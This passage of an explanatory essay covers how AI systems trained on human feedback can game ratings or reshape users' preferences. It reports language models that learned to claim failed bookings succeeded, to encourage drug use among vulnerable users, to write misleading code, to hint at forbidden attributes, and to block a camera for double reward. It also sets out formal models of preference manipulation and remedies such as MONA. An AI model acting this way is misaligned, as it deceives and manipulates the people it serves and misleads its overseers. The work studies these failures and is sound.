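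*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares this method with direct learning, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact it can't change, and what people tell it as evidence about that fact. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's only reason to affect the evidence is to make it more informative. One assumption is that the feedback doesn't itself affect the rest of the world. Under these assumptions, a direct-learning household robot would have no use for a question that everyone answers with yes, because the answer would give it no information about the intended reward.

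This protection depends on the likelihood function, the rule that says how probable each piece of feedback is under each possible goal. In section 1, the leading question looked better to the robot than the honest one because the robot's rule didn't account for the wording. The agent can't learn the right rule from data because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to write it. A common choice assumes that people act more or less rationally towards their goals, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with. A bad rule can also make the agent dismiss a correction it should have accepted.

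The counterfactual agent doesn't need a hand-written likelihood. It can learn how people come to give feedback and predict what they would have said under the default policy. Greater capability helps, since a system that predicts people poorly will also get the counterfactual wrong. But the agent may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Both kinds of agent can require a lot of computation, and both have reasons to gather information in ways that could be harmful, such as forcefully interrogating the user, an example Everitt and colleagues mention.

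Making a learning process uninfluenceable also makes it less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, because the agent's behaviour can affect what modifications they make. Designers therefore have to define the process rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Indirect value learning was meant to spare them that kind of definition. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent plans as if its learning process will never change. It then has no reason to resist or encourage changes, and people remain free to replace the process if it causes trouble.

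A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* raised a more basic objection. Suppose the learning process always selects the same reward function, which measures how much the human teacher smiles. The process is uninfluenceable because nothing the agent does can change the selection, but the agent still has an incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The objection is correct, because uninfluenceability stops the agent from manipulating the choice of reward function but doesn't protect the people who supply the feedback unless the chosen function also rewards leaving them alone.

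### Language models trained on users' ratings

The child and the guards' AI influence the evidence they learn from because they plan ahead. A language model can end up doing something similar without planning. If a misleading answer happens to earn a better rating, training makes such answers more common. This is feedback gaming, which means getting favourable ratings without doing what the rater wants, while the rater's preferences stay the same.

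*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version and trained it on those with especially good or bad ratings. The four kinds of conversation were therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions.

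Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give the model bad ratings when it admitted the error. The trained model claimed the booking had succeeded, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. In the therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use, violence or theft when users wanted that encouragement. In the advice conversations, it left out the drawbacks of harmful actions, because simulated users who took those actions had a good experience and rated the model higher afterwards. Williams and colleagues concede that this last set-up is unrealistic.

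Most real users would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of "gameable" users, who gave good ratings to harmful replies. The background text described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when gameable users made up only 2% of the population, the trained model gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Further tests found the same pattern when the background text did not call these users gullible, though the model still needed some cue that correlated with their ratings.

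Several countermeasures worked poorly:

- Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's results on safety benchmarks, which would have made the problem harder to notice.
- Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.
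- Published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. With 2% gameable users, no difference from the original model remained.

When Williams and colleagues had the trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. They could not tell whether the written reasoning reflected how the model arrived at its replies. The users were simulated, so the experiments show what this kind of training does when some people give such ratings, but not how many people do.

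Behaviour learned in one group of conversations often carried over to others. Later research found a broader version of this effect. In 2025, Anthropic researchers showed that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, according to the UK AISI, a British government institute that has reproduced the experiment. Those models cheated automatic tests rather than people, but the finding is evidence that gaming can spread beyond the task that rewarded it.

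### Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing

Companies more often train on the judgments of paid raters, who are harder to exploit. As Williams and colleagues note, a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that models trained with ordinary RLHF still learn to exploit such weaknesses.

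The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers and a task-specific one trained on judgments of arguments about stories. A program earned its reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, which resembled the tests people wrote in a pilot study. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

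| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly rose in any of the three cases. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people thought of. People spent slightly longer on its output and still made more mistakes. As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

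In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's code. The training program cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer, and the reward models never saw the stories at all. The reward models therefore had no basis for scoring the right answer higher, and the model couldn't learn which answer was right. When they repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

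They then repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy. It can't fully explain the gaming, which disappeared even with the text missing, so the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have mattered.

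Wen's team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because people with little time can't check a long text either. This is a reasonable defence of limiting the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should lack the story too. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models in Wen's study, but it is weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when both the model and its judges have the information they need.

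### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

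The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The model's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company as admitting in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

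OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. A small group of users tried the update before release and seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. The company was using approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It later promised to add one and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good.

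The case supports part of what the simulations suggested. Ratings from real users can push a widely used model towards pleasing people at their expense, and ordinary tests can miss the change. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users. The update also combined several changes, so the exact contribution of the ratings is unknown. Flattery is not always feedback gaming, either. Some users may want it, and others may enjoy it now and regret it later, in which case their own judgments conflict.

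### Training on feedback collected beforehand

One objection is that much training isn't online. In ordinary RLHF, developers finish the reward model before they train the system against it. Nothing the system does during that training can affect what the raters said, so the system can't rig the reward model in Armstrong's sense. Everitt and colleagues analyzed agents that learn while deployed. They expected many of their results to carry over in some form to training in separate phases, but left the details to later research.

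The objection is right about a single round of training on fixed data. However, a fixed reward model can still reflect the raters' weaknesses. If people tend to trust answers that quote statistics, the reward model will score such answers highly, and training will produce more of them. The system can then mislead people it has never encountered. For example, Wen and colleagues' programming model produced wrong programs that passed tests the evaluators wrote only after training had finished. The cut-off problem descriptions cast doubt on the size of this effect, but it remains possible.

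Developers also usually train a model over several rounds. They release a version, collect reactions to it and use them to train the next, the cycle that Williams and colleagues simulated. Each round of training used a fixed set of ratings, but the previous version had helped to produce them. If a version gets good ratings by telling users that failed bookings succeeded, those ratings will train the next version to do the same. Over several rounds, the learner's behaviour shapes the evidence it learns from, even though no version planned this.

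When the data is collected beforehand, developers can still inspect the ratings, remove suspicious ones and test the model before collecting more, which online learning doesn't allow. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, filters caught much of the overt encouragement of harm but little of the subtle steering, so the value of these checks depends on whether the inspectors can recognise the problem.

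### Whether feedback gaming grows with capability

Armstrong's examples give two reasons to expect more gaming from more capable systems. First, an agent that is better at inference can better predict which answers to avoid. In Cake or Death, the agent stops asking once it can predict the programmer's answer with more than 75% confidence. Second, an agent with more influence can give up less reward to steer the answer. The child will sacrifice any amount of reward below 9 to get the mother's answer, so a manipulation that uses up 12 for a weak system and 2 for a strong one is worthwhile only for the strong one. Everitt and colleagues also expect tampering to become more common as capability increases, and they doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely. They therefore prefer designs that remove the motive to tamper, which would work at any level of capability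 as long as their assumptions held.

The experiments don't establish a clear trend. Williams and colleagues repeated their training with Google's Gemma-2 models, and harmful behaviour again increased substantially, even in a version with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), more than three times the size of the original Llama. This doesn't show that larger models game feedback more, especially since the researchers tuned the Gemma training less carefully. They also tried a longer optimisation horizon, training over conversations of up to ten steps, and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They blamed unstable training and predict that better methods will make manipulation more effective.

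Chandna and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. When given the full stories, the newer Llama model earned a higher reward by getting more answers right. Greater capability improves honest work as well as the ability to game the reward, and when honest work earns good ratings, a stronger system has less need to cheat. This was possible in the reading task because the right answer was in the story, and a reward model with access to the story had some chance of recognising it.

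In Williams and colleagues' booking task, the tool had failed, so even a highly skilled system could not honestly report the successful booking that users wanted. In the therapy conversations, gameable users gave good advice worse ratings. Greater skill at the task doesn't help when raters penalise the right answer, and greater skill at recognising people makes such raters easier to find. Capability is therefore most likely to increase gaming where raters prefer a pleasing falsehood or can't check the answer, and to reduce it where they can check and the system can get the answer right.

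More capable systems can also help remove gaming that people have already identified. In 2026, automated researchers run by Chen and colleagues made sycophancy less common in small models, using tests that people had chosen. A model that misleads 2% of its users and treats the rest well is harder to fix, because a test of average behaviour could easily miss the affected conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience in 2025 at 500 million people a week, and 2% of that is ten million people.

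## Changing what people want so that it is easier to satisfy

Preference shaping changes people's preferences while the evidence about them can stay perfectly accurate, whereas feedback gaming makes the evidence unreliable without changing the preferences. Suppose the household robot's owner wants her desk clear every evening. The robot can clear it each day, or it can persuade her not to mind the mess. If its score is her satisfaction, persuading her may score just as well for much less work. She would then be sincere in saying she is content, and the robot's estimate U would match her values V exactly, because the robot has changed V.

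Better inference doesn't protect against this, because U contains no error to correct. A system that learns people's preferences accurately can still do harm if its own actions change those preferences.

### Preferences as part of the environment

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging good habits did. It ends up supporting her unhealthy eating, and Alice is truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the original request.

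Researchers usually model an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward for each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges a step, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Its transition rule

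T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in state θ, leads to s′ and θ′. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that a person in cognitive state θ places on that step. Two cognitive states can put different values on the same step, so someone has to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

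In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. With his ordinary views, Bob values being shown the content at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values it at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his ordinary views. Suppose the system maximises the sum of the values Bob assigns at the time, and doing nothing is worth 0. Over a horizon of H steps, showing him the content at every step scores

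−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

| Horizon | Show the content at every step | Do nothing | Better policy by this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 2 steps | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 3 steps | 100 | 0 | Show the content |
| 10 steps | 800 | 0 | Show the content |

With his original views, Bob would have valued the ten-step policy at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to scoring each step by what the user wants at that moment, because they add up clicks and other signs of engagement as these occur.

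### What a longer horizon changes

If the horizon is long enough, the size of the initial loss stops mattering. Carroll and colleagues prove this for problems with two reward functions, where the person starts with one, a particular action switches them to the other, and nothing switches them back. Their Theorem 1 compares what the system can earn per step in the long run after the switch, as the changed person judges it, with the most it can earn per step without ever making the switch, as the original person judges it. If the average after the switch is higher, then for a sufficiently long horizon every policy that maximises the sum of momentary rewards will make the switch. An advantage of 1 per step eventually repays a one-off loss of 1,000. Nothing in the condition depends on whether the original person would have agreed to the change. (Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, since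 he recovers when the system stops.)

Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of lengthening the horizon. The first two make influence more likely, while the third can make it less likely. First, the system can learn more kinds of influence, since training on ten-step conversations can't teach it a manipulation that takes fifty steps. Second, influence has more time to produce enough reward to make up for any the system gave up earlier, as it does with Bob. Third, a longer horizon can take in harmful effects that a shorter one misses. A clickbait headline gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less afterwards, so a system that counts only the next click will keep using clickbait. A longer horizon gives the system a reason to avoid it, which was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed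 to remove every incentive to influence people.

### Where capability enters

Bob's example holds fixed everything that a more capable system might do better. A small extension shows what would change. Suppose influence loses c at the first step and then gains g at every later step, compared with the best the system could do without it. Suppose also that an attempt works with probability p, and that after a failed attempt the system goes back to serving the person as before. An attempt is then worth making when

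p · g · (H − 1) > c

With Bob's numbers, c and g are both 100, so the system needs a better than even chance of success over three steps, but only a better than one in nine chance over ten. Developers who want agents that can carry out long tasks have reason to train them over more steps, so H tends to grow as the systems become more capable.

A more persuasive system can also lower c. If it finds a gentler introduction to the conspiracy content, one that Bob values at −20 instead of −100, a three-step attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 10%. A system with a better model of people also has a higher p, because it can tell who is likely to change, which argument will work on them and when to make it.

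As capability grows, the gain g can rise or fall. A robot that can clear a desk in seconds has little reason to persuade its owner to care less about tidiness, because it can easily satisfy the preference she already has. Greater capability therefore weakens the incentive to change preferences where it makes existing ones easy to satisfy. The incentive weakens least where people want something that remains hard to provide, such as good health or an end to loneliness. In those cases, lowering a person's expectations may be much easier than meeting them.

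### Easier to satisfy by what measure

The gain g also depends on comparing a person's satisfaction under one set of values with their satisfaction under another, and there is no neutral scale for that comparison. A utility function describes someone's choices equally well if every number in it is multiplied by ten or increased by a thousand. If a system can't change people, the choice of scale doesn't affect how it serves any one of them. Once it can influence which utility function a person ends up with, the choice of scale determines which function the system prefers.

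If Bob the conspiracy theorist valued the content at +10 instead of +100, ten steps of influence would score −100 + 90 = −10, and the system would leave him alone, even though he would make the same choices as before in either cognitive state. The size of the scores also determines the outcome in Armstrong and colleagues' career example. The child would rather hear "banker" (worth 10) than "doctor" (worth 1), but would prefer "doctor" if the designers had multiplied the doctor scores by 20.

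The way designers scale utility functions can determine whether a system prefers contented people or fanatics. Suppose the system can make a man either content with a quiet life or fanatical about building as many statues of his leader as possible. If every utility function runs from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, the quiet life scores close to 1. Ten thousand statues score close to 0, because they are a tiny fraction of what the fanatic wants, so the system prefers contentment. If the designers instead count the quiet life as 1 and each statue as 1, the fanatic scores 10,000 and the system prefers fanatics. A company makes a similar choice when it picks a metric. Maximising the share of users who say they are satisfied would favour contented people, while maximising total clicks would favour people who can't stop clicking.

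Designers might test for manipulation by checking whether a harmless-looking change of units alters the values people end up with. If it does, the system must be steering them. This test would catch a system that turns people into fanatics of one kind or another, but it could miss one that makes people agree to whatever it suggests, because such people are easy to satisfy on almost any scale.

### Eight answers to whose preferences count

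Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each with a different rule for which of a person's successive reward functions to use when evaluating the system. To isolate the choice of objective, they assume the system already has accurate information about all of these functions and how its actions change them.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
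| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Does the same, even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or make the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still push people away from it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
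| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Uses clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct | Requires a contested moral choice, and can still push people away from the chosen values |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

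Several of these resemble current practice. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Extrapolated values would be a form of privileged reward.

Freezing a person's initial preferences removes the system's incentive to change them, because later preferences no longer affect its score, but it can keep the person in a life they have come to hate. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet he will hate it, and will value each further step at −10. A system that maximises his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because every day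 of poetry still satisfies his original ambition, though he no longer has it.

The example refutes the claim that using frozen preferences removes the system's motive to influence people, even though some readers will side with the younger Derek, who accepted that poetry might not make him happy. The system changes what Derek wants because achieving his ambition involves becoming someone who no longer has it. Carroll and colleagues add that there is no limit to how unhappy he could later become, because his later judgement doesn't count toward the score.

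Frozen preferences can also keep people from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he recovers, it will work to convert him back. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will give the same answers.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This allows influence that all versions welcome, which most of the other objectives can't guarantee. But in Bob's case only inaction passes, since his ordinary self objects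 to any conspiracy content.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help one another in acceptable ways without any settled theory of changing preferences. However, the failures occur even though the system has complete knowledge of the person's reward functions, so someone would still have to choose between the objectives even if the system were a better learner.

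### When influence is welcome

Much influence on people's values is welcome. Parents, teachers and therapists all change what people want, and most people would want an AI tutor to change a pupil's interests too. Carroll and colleagues observe that the influence in Bob's example can look desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. Suppose the content is piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves. The first lesson is worth −100 and each later one +100, and most parents would be pleased. The formal structure alone doesn't show which changes are acceptable.

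Ammann, in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change by how the change happens. On her account, a change is illegitimate if the person lacks the ability to determine it and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes that ability. A person's later approval is therefore weak evidence that the change was legitimate. Bob the conspiracy theorist approves of the content, but if it has also taught him to distrust anyone who disagrees, he is less able to change his mind again. The piano pupil, by contrast, can find out what other children do with their afternoons and can eventually quit the piano.

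Ammann gives the example of an assistant that has to guess what its user would like to eat. It could guess better by learning her tastes, or by narrowing them until she always asks for a burger and fries. The assistant could do this without malice, since each small change makes her easier to predict. Ammann expects such systems to push people towards simpler and more uniform values, and cites research that found recommender platforms narrowing the range of what they recommend.

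A commenter on the essay objected that making users more predictable doesn't always help a system. It might do better with a user whose tastes change constantly, provided that almost anything it does pleases her. The commenter also distinguished accidental influence from influence that the system's objective rewards. On this view, most recommender systems choose whatever a user is most likely to engage with right now, and narrower tastes are a side effect, much as television changed how people spend their evenings without anyone planning it. Systems trained to maximise long-term engagement are a greater worry, because changing the user can help them succeed. Ammann largely agreed, but replied that the distinction depends on what counts as the optimiser. A company that keeps whichever short-sighted system earns the most money may steer people as effectively as a single far-sighted system.

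Her criterion plausibly explains what goes wrong, but it is hard to build into a system. A rating can't capture it, because a person whose ability to reconsider has weakened may not notice. Designers would have to make "able to correct the course of the change" measurable, which would again require them to define a difficult human concept by hand.

### Evidence that AI systems can change minds

In theory, certain objectives give a system a motive to change what people want, and there is now quite strong evidence that AI systems are able to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again.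 The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
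| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. Many later returned for another eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their average shift rose to 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance, and the AI still led by about four points.

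In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21p compared with the control group. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years increased it by about 7p.

The AI seems to have outperformed the debaters more by volume than by any special understanding of the person it was talking to. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar lengths and delays, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across conditions, the number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. The experiments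 therefore support the idea that capability makes influence easier, but they are weaker evidence about what a better model of each person would add.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This suggests that one conversation rarely changes anyone's mind permanently. A system that talks to the same person every day would have many more chances, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

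An opinion about a policy is also different from a value. Someone who learns new facts about rail funding may change her view of a proposal while caring about the same things as before. And because the researchers told the models to persuade, the results are evidence that the models have this ability, but not evidence about whether a system trained for some other purpose would have a reason to use it.

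### Evidence about what users reward

Evidence that a system has an incentive to influence people has to come from what they reward when nobody has instructed it to influence them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, those in which a user left moral judgements to the AI, and those in which a user left personal decisions or actions to it, for example by sending a partner a message that the AI had written.

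About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer still. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The AI most commonly distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought, including stories of surveillance and persecution. Users usually sought this validation and built on it.

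Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in a way that seemed contrary to their own values, and some said that a message they had sent "wasn't me". The classifiers found no case in which a user had visibly taken on a value judgement that wasn't their own, but the method could easily miss such cases because it depends on users expressing regret or recognition within the same conversation.

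Users had rated a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, and in those where a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. It was well below average where users had acted against their values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs, probably because the signs of those harms often include regret. Users can therefore give high ratings to conversations that harm them if they don't recognise the harm, so a system trained directly on these ratings would have some incentive to validate false beliefs.

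But developers don't have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select one. Selecting from more replies barely changed how often the selected reply was disempowering. The preference model was much less biased towards such replies than users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't reduce them much either.

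Troubling conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the models, since users may also have changed or become more willing to confide, so the trend is weak evidence that greater capability was the cause.

Neither study shows a system learning to change people's lasting values because doing so raised its score. Hackenburg and colleagues show that systems can influence people when instructed to, and Sharma and colleagues show that users sometimes reward conditions that make such influence easier. The claim that a capable system would use this ability to earn those rewards rests mainly on the theory and on experiments with simulated users, such as those by Williams and colleagues.

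### Short horizons with human approval

If influence pays off through later rewards, designers can stop later rewards from affecting training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the reward expected afterwards. MONA replaces the expected later reward with an overseer's judgement:

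score of a step = immediate reward + approval

The overseer bases its approval on an estimate of how useful the step will be for the future, without seeing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but none to control later states, rewards or approvals. Bob's system would receive −100 for the first piece of conspiracy content, plus whatever approval a sensible overseer gives it. The +100s that Bob would later assign would not count toward that step. A purely myopic system would use clickbait, but MONA can also avoid this, because an overseer who foresees the loss of trust can give clickbait low approval.

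In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that its poor programs could pass. With MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote better programs, which the researchers confirmed with tests the model hadn't seen. In a second experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. It learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary with ordinary training, but not with MONA. In a third, set in a small grid world, agents with longer horizons learned to block a camera so that they could collect a reward twice. None of these experiments involved a change in anyone's preferences, so the claim that MONA helps against preference shaping is still an inference from how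 it works.

The trade-off is that the method can't teach a system good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts until after the game. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose downside risks they consider limited.

A second limitation is that MONA doesn't prevent harmful actions that pay off within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. If developers treated a whole conversation as one step, that step would include all of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The system also still has an incentive to convince the overseer that its present action is a good idea, and the more persuasive it is, the harder it is for the overseer to judge that action well.

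Approval must also be based on foresight alone. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after a fixed copy of the model had completed the loan task, the hinting returned. Developers will be tempted to base approval on outcomes because this takes less effort than careful judgement and is often more accurate.

### Leaving out the effects that pass through preferences

Another remedy keeps the long horizon but changes which effects count towards an action's score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines delicate state as any part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as people's preferences. Even if the system knows that its actions will change the delicate state, it scores each action as if that state had developed as it would have under some default action, such as doing nothing.

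By default, Bob keeps his ordinary views. The system therefore scores ten steps of conspiracy content at 10 × −100 = −1,000, even though Bob would come to enjoy it. Changing his mind would not raise this score, so the system has no incentive to do so. If Bob would have become interested in conspiracies anyway, the system would take that into account, whereas a system that used his initial preferences throughout would not.

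This is close to the natural shifts objective in Carroll and colleagues' comparison and shares its weaknesses. The system gets no credit for improving anyone's values, which excludes much of what tutors and therapists do. It can still push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Someone also has to choose the default, and doing nothing is hard to define for an assistant that people already consult every day.

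The calculation requires knowing how people would have changed if the system had behaved differently. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that experiments can't in general establish this beyond a single step, so designers must rely on a causal model of how preferences develop. Greater capability could help here, as it does for Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual agent.

But a system with no motive to change people can still change them by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt assume that the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear from many sides and can think for themselves, but they describe proving stability as an open problem. The assumption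 is harder to accept for a system that hundreds of millions of people talk to every week than for one with limited reach, because the larger system could unintentionally push all of those people slightly in the same direction.

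## Inconsistent human judgments

A system can leave people's preferences alone, receive honest feedback and still learn the wrong values, because people make mistakes. They put off work they care about, forget what they meant to do and answer differently when someone rewords the question. A learner has to decide which choices reflect a person's values and which are errors, and it can easily mistake one for the other. When a person's judgments conflict, a learner that controls how it asks questions can also draw out whichever one suits it.

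### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose the household robot has watched its owner for years and can predict with certainty that she will leave her papers on the desk tonight. It still doesn't know whether to put them away, because each of these explanations predicts the same behaviour:

| What she values | How she chooses | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Papers left out | She always does what is best by her values | Leave them |
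| Papers put away | She always does what is worst by her values | Put them away |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine | Anything, since no outcome matters to her |
| Papers put away | She is too tired by evening to do it | Put them away |

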